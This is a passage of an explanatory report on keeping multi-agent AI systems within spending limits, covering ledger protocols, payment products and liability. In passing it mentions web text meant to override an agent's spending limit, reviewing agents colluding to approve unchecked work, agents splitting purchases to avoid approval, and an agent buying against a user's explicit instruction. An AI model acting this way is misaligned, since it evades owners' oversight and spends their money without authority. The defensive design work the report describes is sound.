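Before dividing anything, the orchestrator keeps back a reserve, typically 10% to 15%. It can then divide the rest equally, let agents request amounts up to a cap, or use estimates of how hard each task is:

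agent's budget = (total − reserve) × agent's weight / sum of all weights

If a budget of 100 dollars keeps 10 in reserve and the rest is divided by weights of 3, 2 and 1, the research, forecasting and writing agents would get 45, 30 and 15 dollars. An equal division would give them 30 each. Agents that request their share have an incentive to exaggerate, as in any central allocation, and a cap only limits how much they can exaggerate.

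When an agent finishes, its unused money joins the reserve in a common pool. If the forecasting agent spends 18 of its 30 dollars, the pool grows from 10 to 22 dollars, and the orchestrator can give some of that to the research agent. This leaves less money stuck with agents that don't need it, although an agent that stalls can still hold its share until the deadline.

Ye and Tan tested the rule with three agents, a researcher, an analyst and a reporter, that covered 50 topics on a budget of 100,000 tokens per topic. They report no violations, which is unsurprising because the software checked the sum of the sub-budgets before handing them out. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens still used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. Providers report a model call's token use only when the call ends, so a monitor that checks between calls can block the next call but can't stop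 one that is using too many tokens. The software can guarantee a limit on actual use only if, before each call, it reserves the most tokens the call could use.

### Why narrower permissions are not enough

Many delegation systems let an agent pass on a permission only in the same or a narrower form. This stops a sub-agent from gaining permissions its orchestrator never had, but it doesn't stop two sub-agents from both spending the same money.

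Suppose the orchestrator may spend up to 10 dollars on housing data. It allows the research agent to spend up to 10 dollars on rental listings and the forecasting agent to spend up to 10 dollars on price histories. Each permission is narrower than the orchestrator's own, and a seller who checks either one will find it valid, but together they allow 20 dollars of purchases.

Zhu and Wang point out this gap in AIP, a protocol for agents' identities and permissions. An AIP permission has a dollar ceiling, which can only shrink as agents delegate the permission to others. But the ceiling applies to each permission separately, and AIP doesn't record a running balance. A seller can verify a permission without contacting anyone, so it can't know what another holder has just spent.

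### Moving a budget instead of copying it

Khan, whose catalogue of overruns appeared in the previous section, also wrote a library in which a budget, like a banknote, can be used only once. Splitting a 10-dollar budget into 6 and 4 destroys the original 10. Spending replaces a budget with a smaller one and a receipt for claiming a refund if the call costs less than expected. A program can also merge two leftover budgets into one. If it loses a budget, the group just spends less than it could have.

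The library uses the programming language Rust, whose compiler keeps track of which part of a program owns each value. A program that copies a budget, spends it twice or uses it after handing it over will not compile. The limit itself comes from ordinary arithmetic. Before each model call, the library reserves an upper estimate of the cost, and it refuses the call if the estimate doesn't fit. If no estimate is too low, then

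total actual cost ≤ total reserved ≤ original budget

Khan compared several arrangements by having three sub-agents call Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same moment, in 30 trials per arrangement. Each call cost 23 units (thousandths of a cent), and the library reserved 31 units for it.

| Arrangement | Budget | Calls made | Units spent | Trials over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
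| Shared counter with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Three equal shares | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Three equal shares | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Without a lock, all three agents read the counter before any of them had recorded its cost. A shared ledger therefore also fails unless it checks the budget and reserves the money in one step, which a lock forces the agents to do one at a time. The safe arrangements left money unused. Two calls would have cost only 46 units, but two reservations of 31 exceeded the budget of 60, and shares of 20 were too small for even one call.

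As Khan acknowledges, a properly locked counter is as safe as a split budget, but the compiler ensures that a programmer can't forget the lock. This protection is valuable where several people work on the same code, but it only works within a single program. Rust can't stop two computers from each holding a record of the same 10 dollars. The protection is also of little immediate use to most developers, since none of the 21 projects in the catalogue uses Rust.

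Cautious estimates can also block calls that the budget could cover. By default the library reserves about four to six times a call's actual cost. In a test with 40 tasks and a limit of 5 cents, it completed 22 tasks, refused 18 and spent 4.04 cents. Almost a cent was left, but evidently not enough for the next reservation. Asking the provider to count the tokens first brings the reservation close to the actual cost but adds roughly one to two seconds per call. Even then, the estimate can be too low for models whose hidden reasoning is billed, because a limit on the length of the answer may not cover that reasoning. A firm that uses such models needs the provider to limit the reasoning as well.

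*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes another library, written in Python, in which a sound rule failed in the code. The library subtracts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's when the parent hands over work. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 100 dollars could give a sub-agent minus 20 dollars and be left with 120. The two amounts still added up to 100, so a check of the sum would have passed. The next version required every amount to be zero or more.

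### When a payment times out

These methods assume that the software receives a reply showing whether a payment went through. If that reply is lost, a firm can buy three files on a budget for two, as in the earlier example from Zhu and Wang, who built their protocol to prevent this. The table tracks the money of a firm that has 4 dollars and two agents, A and B, each allowed to buy one 2-dollar file.

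| Event | If the firm refunds after a timeout | If the firm waits for proof |
|---|---|---|
| B buys a file | 2 spent, 2 left for A | 2 spent, 2 left for A |
| A sends a payment and the reply gets lost | 2 spent, 2 on hold | 2 spent, 2 on hold |
| A's time limit passes | 2 spent, 2 go to B | 2 spent, 2 still on hold |
| B tries to buy another file | B pays, 4 spent | The software refuses |
| A's payment completes after all | 6 spent | 4 spent |

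A longer time limit would make the mistake rarer without ruling it out. When the limit passes without a reply, the orchestrator can't tell whether the payment failed or the reply is just late, and a refund is safe only if the payment failed. Buying the file and asking for the money back later isn't a full solution either, because the seller may refuse and the firm will have exceeded its budget in the meantime.

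Zhu and Wang send every payment through a gateway, a trusted program between the agents and the sellers. A payment goes through the following steps:

1. **Reserve.** The agent's ledger moves the maximum charge out of the available money and saves a record of the payment, with a unique identifier, to permanent storage.
2. **Quarantine.** The ledger marks the money as possibly spent and signs a permit. Only after saving both does it let the request leave.
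3. **Accept.** The gateway checks the permit and records the payment. If the same request arrives again, the gateway returns the earlier answer instead of paying twice.
4. **Settle.** An authentic receipt moves the actual charge to "spent" and releases the rest.
5. **Recover.** If no receipt arrives, the ledger asks the gateway. The money becomes available again only if the gateway certifies that it never accepted the request and has blocked it for good. Otherwise the money stays in quarantine, or the firm writes it off.

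The order of saving and sending makes the protocol safe in a crash. If the ledger crashes after reserving money but before signing the permit, the request can't have been sent, so the ledger can release the money by itself. If it crashes after signing, the request may have been sent, so the ledger needs evidence from the gateway before releasing the money. This can leave money idle, but it prevents two agents from spending the same dollar.

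For x402 purchases, a firm could probably get similar evidence from the blockchain. The buyer's signed permission expires at a stated time, so if the blockchain shows no transfer after that time, the firm could safely reuse the money. Waiting works here because the blockchain rejects late transfers, whereas a payment can still complete after an orchestrator's own time limit has passed.

### The ledger equation

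At every moment, each unit of the budget is in exactly one of six places:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + spent + written off = issued

A + T + R + Q + C + F = B

Money is in transit (T) after one agent's ledger has sent it and before another's has accepted it, and neither agent can spend it during that time. A 100-dollar budget might consist of 40 dollars available, 10 in transit, 5 reserved, 15 in quarantine, 28 spent and 2 written off. Zhu and Wang prove the equation by checking every action the protocol allows. Each action moves a unit from one place to one other, so if the equation held before the action, it holds afterwards.

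They also prove that every payment the gateway accepts corresponds to exactly one ledger entry, because the books could balance even with a real payment missing. Settled charges plus the most that all unresolved payments could cost therefore never exceed the money issued. In the example, the firm has spent 28 dollars, and its unresolved and written-off payments could add at most 17 more.

The equation also protects the budget when two branches of work merge. Suppose two agents each report to an editing agent that 10 dollars remain, and both mean the same 10 dollars. Adding the reports would give a total of 20 dollars when only 10 remain. The protocol lets the editing agent combine two budgets only if they share no units, and closes both old budgets in the same step.

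### Agents that lose contact

No protocol can let every agent keep spending from a shared budget when the network fails without risking overspending. Suppose the research and forecasting agents both know that their shared budget has one dollar left, and then they lose contact. If each agent must be able to spend without asking anyone, each will approve a one-dollar purchase when only it receives a request. If both receive requests, neither can tell whether the other has received one, so both approve and the group spends two dollars. Zhu and Wang add that deciding by coin toss doesn't guarantee that the group stays within budget, because both coins can come up in favour of paying.

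If each dollar is allotted to one agent before contact fails, agents that lose contact can provably keep spending safely, up to the amounts they already hold. An agent that runs out has to stop, even if another has plenty of unspent money.

Their protocol therefore combines the two methods from the 10-dollar example. Agents pay from their own escrow shares and need a coordinator only to move money between shares. To reduce stranding, Zhu and Wang suggest allotting money according to expected demand, keeping small emergency reserves in several places, and rebalancing before a planned disconnection. Poor forecasts would make the system less useful but couldn't cause overspending.

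### Testing the protocol

Zhu and Wang checked small versions of the protocol with TLA+, a language for describing a system precisely enough that a program can explore every state the system can reach. The main model had two agents and two units of budget, and it included crashes, restarts, timeouts and late payments. The program explored all 16,592 distinct states and found no violation. When they changed the protocol to refund money after a timeout, the program found the flaw after only a few steps. In another model, they let an agent combine outdated budget certificates without checking whether they overlapped, which produced eight claims on four units.

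These checks are good at catching design mistakes, but they add little support for the ledger equation. In the main model, every unit had a single location by definition, so the model couldn't have represented a unit in two places at once. The general proof is a written argument that no computer has checked.

They also built a working version from two programs with separate databases and ran it through ten scenarios. Nine times they killed a program, for instance just before or just after it saved a reservation. A separate checker found no violations in the saved records from any scenario. It did detect the overspending when they put the refund rule back in.

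The crash tests add useful evidence because many budget errors arise in the moments around a save. But they didn't cover moving money between agents' databases or combining two budgets, and they involved no language models or real sellers. A company that builds its own version would still have to show that its code follows each step of the protocol.

### What the proofs take for granted

The guarantee covers only payments that pass through the gateway. If the research agent also has a card number or wallet key, it can pay a seller directly, and the ledger will show money that has already been spent. A firm has to keep such credentials away from its agents and watch for tools that make purchases themselves.

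The gateway must know the largest possible charge and be able to enforce that maximum. An ordinary x402 purchase meets this requirement because the buyer signs for an exact amount. The requirement isn't met if a service reveals its price only afterwards, or if the maximum leaves out taxes or later adjustments. In those cases, Zhu and Wang advise either reserving enough for the worst case or no longer claiming a hard limit.

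Receipts must be authentic and complete. If a seller issues receipts but can't answer questions about a lost one, the protocol still prevents overspending, but the money may stay in quarantine forever. If the only evidence of spending is an agent's own report, the ledger can be consistent and still not match the bill.

Finally, the proofs assume that the manager issues the budget only once. A manager who signs two separate 100-dollar budgets against the same bank account can lose 200 dollars while both ledgers balance. The proofs also assume that the ledger and the gateway have not been compromised. They cover crashes and malicious agents, but not an attacker who controls the database.

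### Waste within the limit

A ledger records a 4-dollar payment for a file the same way whether the price was fair, the result of collusion, or paid for an empty table. In the TeamBench task, no team under the hard limit ran more than 20 commands, but only two of five met all the requirements. The software refused as many as 32 further commands in a single attempt, so at least some agents had not planned for the limit.

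Limits can also reduce the quality of the work. Ye and Tan had pairs of agents write and review code for 70 problems, with and without a contract. The contract cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, partly because it allowed three rounds of revision instead of six. The success rate was 52.9% with the contract and 60.0% without it. Chance could explain that difference, but the sample is too small to rule out a real loss of several percentage points. Many firms would still accept that loss to save 90% of the tokens.

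A malicious or confused agent can do harm without exceeding any limit, by wasting its whole share or tying it up in payments that never resolve. Zhu and Wang recommend capping how much each sub-agent may reserve, limiting how fast it can make requests and how far it can delegate, and asking a person to review large amounts that stay in quarantine. Smaller shares reduce the damage one bad agent can do, but they also make more of the money unavailable to the good agents that need it.

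## Payment controls on offer and what they leave open

Most firms will use the limits that come with a payment product rather than build their own ledger protocol. Those limits may apply to one payment, one agent or a whole group of agents. A firm that mistakes one kind for another can leave its total spending uncontrolled, even if it sets every limit carefully.

### What works today and what is only planned

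AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service called AgentCore payments. It opened to all customers on 18 August 2026 and supports both x402 and MPP, according to AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). Each payment belongs to a payment session, which has an expiry time and can have a budget. The service compares each payment with the remaining budget before signing it, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*. The firm in the rent-report example could open a one-hour session with a 40-dollar budget for its research agent. But the budget is optional, according to AWS's *Create a payment session*, so a developer who leaves it out gets only the time limit.

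Fireblocks, a company that safeguards digital assets for businesses, documents controls for agents that pay over x402. The money sits in a vault account that belongs to the customer. The agent asks Fireblocks to sign each payment, and Fireblocks first checks the request against rules the customer has written. The documentation gives setup instructions and advises customers to try the rules on test networks before using real money.

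Cloudflare Wallets is mostly a plan. *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* (Papper) describes an Account Wallet for a person or firm and separate Virtual Wallets for its agents, each with its own limits. As of 19 August 2026, users could only reserve a wallet name, which can't send, receive or hold money (Cloudflare, 2026). Cloudflare's tool for sellers is further along. *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported on 30 September that the company's Monetization Gateway, which lets websites charge agents in USDC, was in a closed test with eligible American buyers and sellers.

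Google's AP2 is a published standard, but it only records permission and must be used with a payment method. Mastercard has launched its service for machine payments, though its product page still describes partners as testing it.

The table compares the three products that control an agent's wallet. "Not documented" means the company's description of its payment controls doesn't mention the feature.

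| Control | AWS AgentCore payments | Fireblocks | Cloudflare Wallets (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per payment | Not documented | Yes | Yes |
| Cap per period | Optional budget for each session | Hourly or daily | Allowance, such as 100 dollars a week |
| Approved payees | Separate rules can restrict which tools an agent calls | List of permitted addresses | List of permitted merchants |
| Human approval | Separate rules can require it before a tool call | Above an amount the firm chooses | To exceed a limit |
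| Expiry and revocation | Sessions expire, and the firm can delete them | Firm can revoke an agent's credentials; expiry not documented | Owner can remove funds; expiry not documented |
| Total across a delegation tree | Not documented | Balance of a vault that the agents share | Not documented beyond the account's balance |
| Limits on sequences of payments | Separate rules for tool calls | Not documented | Not documented |
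| Proof of delivery | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| Refund or dispute | Not documented | Not documented; transfers are irreversible | Not documented |

The controls are most complete for what a wallet can check by itself, such as how much an agent is paying and to whom. Delivery is harder to check because a purchased file doesn't pass through the wallet. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) points out that x402 doesn't confirm that a service arrived either. Fireblocks recommends comparing the blockchain's record of each transfer with the facilitator's. A match shows that the firm paid what its agent signed for, but it doesn't verify the quality of the file.

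### Why the limit belongs outside the agent

The simplest control is a spending limit written into the agent's instructions, such as "spend no more than 40 dollars". It works only if the model keeps an accurate count and obeys the limit every time. A seller's web page may contain text designed to override it. An honest agent can also misread a reply as permission to spend, or pay twice because of an unexpected retry. AWS gives these two errors as reasons for its session budget. In the TeamBench experiment, most teams that could see their running total still exceeded the limit until software refused the extra commands.

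A spending limit enforced outside the model doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Fireblocks' agent software contains no spending cap, and the company tells customers to rely on its signing rules instead. The agent never holds the private key needed to sign a payment, so someone who takes over the agent or the computer it runs on can make only the payments that the rules allow.

A spending limit works only if the ability to change it is also controlled. AWS separates the permission to create payment sessions from the permission to pay. Its *IAM roles for AgentCore payments* warns developers not to give both to the same program, because it could open a new session with a larger budget whenever the old one ran out. A 40-dollar budget would then effectively not limit the agent's spending. Fireblocks similarly suggests requiring two people to approve any change to the rules.

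Instructions are still useful for what a counter can't measure, such as whether the twenty files an agent bought before the wallet's cap stopped it were worth buying. An instruction to compare three sellers before paying might save more money than a tighter cap, but the firm shouldn't rely on it to limit spending.

### When each payment looks fine

In August 2026, InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* criticised Cloudflare's three planned controls (an allowance, a merchant list and a maximum transaction size) because each checks only the current payment against a fixed limit. None supports a rule about how payments relate, such as a ban on paying two vendors for the same thing within an hour.

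An allowance adds up earlier payments, so the criticism only partly applies to it. But if the research agent and the forecasting agent each buy the same 2-dollar file from approved sellers, both purchases still pass all three tests. InfoQ also notes that Cloudflare hasn't published what happens when several payments arrive at once. If the wallet checks them all before subtracting any, their sum can exceed the allowance. Separate checks failed in the same way in the proofs about shared budgets.

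AWS has released a language called Dogwood for writing rules about sequences. The examples in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* include:

- allowing a transfer only to an account that the agent looked up earlier
- making each approval good for one transfer
- requiring several steps in a fixed order
- refusing a transfer that would bring the last five minutes' total to 3,000

Under the last rule, an agent making transfers of 1,000 could complete two, and the software would refuse the third.

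A one-word difference in these rules can let payments exceed a cap. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes AWS's example of a 5,000-dollar cap and three transfers of 2,000 dollars sent at the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, for a total of 6,000 dollars, because none has completed when the rule is checked. A rule that adds up requested transfers refuses the third because it would bring the total to 6,000 dollars.

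In the safe version, a transfer that fails after the software has authorised it apparently still counts towards the total until the time window passes. The agent may therefore have to stop even though the money is still there, as with the quarantined money in Zhu and Wang's protocol.

AWS's example of a single-use approval seems to have the same problem. The rule allows a transfer if no other transfer has completed since the approval. Two transfers sent together would both meet this condition because neither has completed yet, so one approval could release two payments. AWS advises developers to wait for the result of one action before starting another that depends on it, but an agent that routinely makes several calls at once might not wait. A firm should therefore test such a rule with simultaneous payments before relying on it.

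The rules also cover at most the past 24 hours, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, so they can't enforce a weekly budget. They count only within one session, and the program making the requests chooses the session's identifier, so it can reset the count by starting another session. AWS says such a limit won't stop a determined caller. An administrator can also reset the count by accident, because adding or updating one of these rules ends every open session, and the next session starts with an empty history. An agent that had spent 2,000 of a 3,000 limit before the change could then spend another 3,000.

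AWS's examples concern tool calls that pass through its gateway, a shared entry point for agents' requests. A firm would need to route its agents' purchases through the gateway too, because the rule would not count any that bypassed it.

### One limit for a whole tree

With AWS's payment sessions, the firm could repeat the mistake from the opening example by opening a 40-dollar session for each of three sub-agents when its total budget is 100 dollars. To prevent this, the program that opens the sessions has to keep their combined budgets to 100 dollars or less.

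AWS's sequence rules come closer to covering several agents. If the orchestrator and its sub-agents all run on AWS's agent service, within one account and region, the identity needed to follow a session can pass from one agent to the next. But each rule counts only the events at the gateway it applies to, so a group that pays through two gateways would have two separate totals. Rules specifically for handoffs between agents are still on Dogwood's list of future features, according to InfoQ.

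Fireblocks offers a more direct solution. A firm can give a team of agents one vault, and the agents together can't spend more than its balance. With 100 dollars in the vault and no refills, even the 1,555-dollar cascade described earlier would stop at 100. Each refill lets the agents spend more, though, and Fireblocks recommends topping up regularly instead of depositing a large sum. The table shows the most that ten agents could spend in seven days under different arrangements.

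| Arrangement | Most the group could spend |
|---|---|
| One shared vault of $100, no refills | $100 |
| One shared vault, refilled to $100 each day | $700 |
| Ten vaults, each refilled to $20 each day | $1,400 |
| The same ten vaults, each with a daily cap of $10 | $700 |

Separate vaults prevent a compromised agent from touching the others' money, while a single faulty agent could spend everything in a shared vault before the others have started. This is the same choice as between a common ledger and escrow shares. The firm can combine the two approaches by giving each agent a daily spending cap within a shared vault.

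A shared vault protects the firm better than it protects sellers. Fireblocks' agent can check the balance before signing, but signing doesn't reduce the balance. Ten agents could therefore all sign payments that draw on the same 5 dollars, and only one payment would settle, as with any shared x402 wallet. A seller who has prepared several files without being paid may stop serving the firm's agents.

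AWS seems to handle this step more carefully. According to its *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, written during the preview, a payment doesn't count against the budget if signing fails after the service has deducted the amount. This suggests that the service sets the money aside before signing. Returning the money after a failed signing is safe, unlike refunding it after a timeout, because nobody can collect a payment that the wallet never signed.

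The documentation for the three products doesn't describe a budget that applies across several levels of delegation. In the research designs by Ye and Tan and by Zhu and Wang, whatever an agent gives a helper comes out of the agent's own budget. A firm could add this rule to the program that opens sessions or vaults. If the research agent has 40 dollars and gives a helper 10, the program lowers the research agent's limit to 30 before opening the helper's session. When the helper finishes with 4 dollars unspent, the program closes the helper's session, waits until no signed payment can still go through, and raises the research agent's limit to 34.

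The program could also refuse to open a session more than two levels below the orchestrator. The shared limit already caps total spending, but in the cascade example agents could spend all of it on passing work to one another. Restricting the number of levels would reduce the share of the budget spent this way.

A limit on speed is easier to apply to a whole group. AWS lets a firm restrict how many requests one user can make, how many model tokens they can use and how long they can hold connections open, across all the agents behind a gateway. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) describes these limits as working per second or per minute, and gives the example of an agent that retries a failing tool all night. If the limit is 30 calls a minute and each call costs 10 cents, the group can spend at most $3 a minute, but that still adds up to $1,440 over eight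 hours. The limit gives anyone monitoring the agents time to notice the problem.

### Trading halts

Stock exchanges have long used automatic halts to give people that time. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows how they can help. An automated program in Chicago was selling a very large number of stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows share prices. It sold at a rate based on recent trading volume, regardless of price. Fast traders bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which increased the volume, so the program sold faster. Prices collapsed within minutes. An automatic rule then stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price soon began to recover. Some individual shares kept trading at absurd prices for several more minutes, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

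The crash resembles a spending cascade in that each program responded to activity that other programs created. A firm could copy the remedy by freezing all payments when its agents together spend more than, say, $5 in a minute. Cloudflare plans something similar for single accounts. Papper writes that a person will be able to review unexpectedly fast spending and then raise the limit or leave it in place.

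Freezing agents' payments differs from pausing trading on an exchange in several ways. The pause in Chicago gave traders time to return with new offers, which stopped the fall. Pausing a cascade of agent payments brings no such correction, and agents that treat a refused payment as an ordinary error may start again as soon as the freeze ends. An exchange can also stop everyone who trades a contract there, but a firm's agents may pay through several wallets, and freezing one leaves the others working. Exchanges could cancel the worst trades of 2010, whereas a stablecoin transfer is irreversible, so the freeze has to come before the money leaves.

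A halt also doesn't prevent slow losses. An agent that buys one useless 2-dollar file every hour would never set off a 5-dollar alarm but would waste 48 dollars a day.

### Collateral, clearing and underwriting

Other financial safeguards specify in advance who will cover a loss. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes one proposal, the Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), from researchers at Microsoft, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two startups. They argue that better training can make an agent's mistakes rarer but can't guarantee that a customer is reimbursed for one.

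For ordinary jobs, such as writing a report, ARS would use escrow. The buyer's fee goes into a locked account, and the seller receives it only after someone has verified the work. This differs from the escrow shares in the earlier proofs, which divide a budget among agents. ARS's escrow would help the firm that receives last year's rents instead of this year's, because the 2 dollars would still be in the account. But if a reviewing agent verifies the work, the collusion experiments suggest that it may learn to approve work it hasn't checked. Escrow also adds a step to every purchase, and that step could cost more than a file priced at a few cents.

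Some jobs require the agent to handle the customer's money before anyone can judge the result. For example, a customer may ask an agent to change 10,000 US dollars into Canadian dollars by the end of the day. ARS would require the agent's provider to post collateral first. If the provider posts 2,000 dollars and the agent loses everything, the customer gets back only a fifth of the money. Full collateral would cover the whole loss, but the provider would have to lock up 10,000 dollars for each job, which few small providers could afford.

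The provider might then use the same 10,000 dollars as security for five customers. This would repeat the shared-budget error, since each customer could check that the money exists without seeing the other four claims on it. Collateral therefore needs the same kind of ledger as spending. Collateral also covers only the provider's failures. If the firm's own orchestrator starts too many sub-agents and every seller delivers what it promised, no seller owes the firm anything.

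Lichtenberg compares the logic of ARS to that of a clearinghouse, which stands between the two sides of a trade. If one side fails to pay, the clearinghouse still pays the other, using money that its members have deposited. This stops one failure from spreading to everyone who was counting on the payment. Clearing suits markets where people owe each other money for days or months. An x402 buyer normally pays before receiving the file, so the seller isn't exposed to a later default once the payment has settled. Clearing would be more useful for agents that buy on credit or settle in batches. Mastercard's settlement guarantee already gives sellers some of this protection. Neither clearing nor Mastercard's guarantee would help a buyer whose agent bought the wrong thing.

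Underwriting comes closest to solving that problem. A third party charges a premium and promises to reimburse the customer if the agent fails. In its simplest form:

premium = chance of failure × size of the loss + costs and profit

If an agent has a 1% chance of losing $1,000 on a job, the premium has to be more than $10. An insurer that covers 1,000 such jobs expects about ten failures and $10,000 in losses. If the failures are independent, the actual number will usually be fairly close to ten, and the premiums will roughly cover the losses.

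Agents that run the same model may not fail independently. In the extreme case, all 1,000 jobs succeed together 99% of the time and fail together 1% of the time. The average loss is still 10,000 dollars, but the insurer could owe a million dollars in one day. In the server experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, nearly every copy of a model chose the same machine, so such similarity is a realistic concern. An insurer could limit how many customers it covers with one model, or hold larger reserves, which would raise premiums.

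Nobody yet has a good way to estimate the chance that a particular agent will fail at a particular task. The ARS paper predicts that pricing this risk accurately will be the main bottleneck. Car insurers can rely on decades of accident records, while an agent's model may change several times a year. An underwriter might begin with small, repetitive purchases, which would soon produce enough claims to learn from.

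### Caps, approvals and split purchases

One objection to strict limits is that they stop useful work. An agent that runs out of money when a job is 95% done has wasted nearly all of what it spent. The tests of hard limits described earlier found no clear loss of quality, but they were too small to rule one out.

Papper argues the opposite, that caps give agents more freedom. An owner doesn't have to worry much about an agent with 10 dollars, so the agent can try dozens of services that cost a few cents each without asking anyone. The owner would want to supervise an agent with 1,000 dollars more closely. This argument is persuasive for exploring cheap services but weaker for a single large purchase, where the cap either allows the whole price or blocks the purchase. Cloudflare plans an override that lets a person approve a one-time addition of money, which would help as long as that person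 is available.

People may also approve requests without reading them. An employee who receives 200 requests a day would probably start doing this, since spending 30 seconds on each would take an hour and 40 minutes. At 30 dollars an hour, each 30-second review would cost 25 cents, an eighth of the price of a 2-dollar file, and the approver usually can't inspect the file before paying for it. Asking for approval makes more sense for a new seller or a large amount, where one decision covers more money and the approver has something to check. Fireblocks supports this by sending only payments above a chosen threshold to a person's phone.

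However, an agent can get around an approval threshold by splitting a purchase. If purchases over 20 dollars need approval, it can buy a 30-dollar package in two halves of 15. AWS gives a similar example, in which an agent places a series of orders that are each too small to need approval. An agent can also avoid approval unintentionally. A research agent could spend 200 dollars on 100 listings at 2 dollars each, and none of the purchases would need approval.

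The firm could set the threshold on each seller's running total instead, so that the eleventh 2-dollar file from the same seller would need approval. This would catch simple splitting, but it could fail if the agent spreads its purchases across sellers or sub-agents, or if one seller uses several wallets. A cap on the group's total spending doesn't have this weakness, because a 30-dollar purchase uses the same amount of the budget however the agents divide it. Approvals work better for checking unusual purchases than for limiting total spending.

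### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

Suppose the firm signs a valid mandate for up to 40 dollars of rental listings, and its agent spends all of it on listings from the wrong city. The firm cannot use any of them, yet every check has worked, because the signature is genuine, the amount is within the limit, and the seller delivered what it had advertised.

The firm would probably bear this loss. A firm is normally bound by a poor purchase that a human buyer had the authority to make, and a seller can cite the mandate as evidence that the same should apply here. Unless the agent's supplier had promised to cover such mistakes, the firm would have to show that the supplier was at fault to recover the loss. Chandler Fang, who founded one of the startups behind ARS, told Lichtenberg that the financial system can currently handle such transactions only by passing all liability back to a human.

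The case is different if the agent had no authority to buy. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than 30 dollars but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a valid order from the user's account, the payment service has a valid charge, and the AI company has the instruction not to buy. All three records can be accurate, but none links the charge to the task. The user may have approved the agent's access to the shop weeks earlier, and that general permission still lets the agent check out.

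The article proposes a signed record that links the user, the agent and the task, and sets limits for that task alone. For the shirt, the limits would allow 15 minutes of searching but forbid any purchase or transfer of spending power to another agent. The retailer could then refuse the order because the record forbids it. AP2's signed mandates can supply part of this evidence by preserving what each party saw. They would help less with the wrong-city listings, because nobody disputes that the firm gave permission.

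New laws may improve records of what agents do before they settle who pays. In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, a US bill that would generally require certain agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the national standards agency to identify or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated authority. The bill doesn't expressly require a single chain of evidence across the retailer, the payment service and the AI company, which the shirt buyer would need.

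Until the rules are clearer, whether a firm gets its money back may depend as much on how its agent paid as on who was at fault. A firm that pays by card can usually dispute a charge, although a valid mandate could weaken its case. A seller who accepts payments through Stripe can choose to refund them. With a stablecoin transfer over x402, the firm has to persuade the seller to send the money back. Doing that for a single 2-dollar file would take more effort than the file is worth. If the agent has bought 1,000 such files from 300 sellers, the firm could lose 2,000 dollars without having any single claim worth pursuing.
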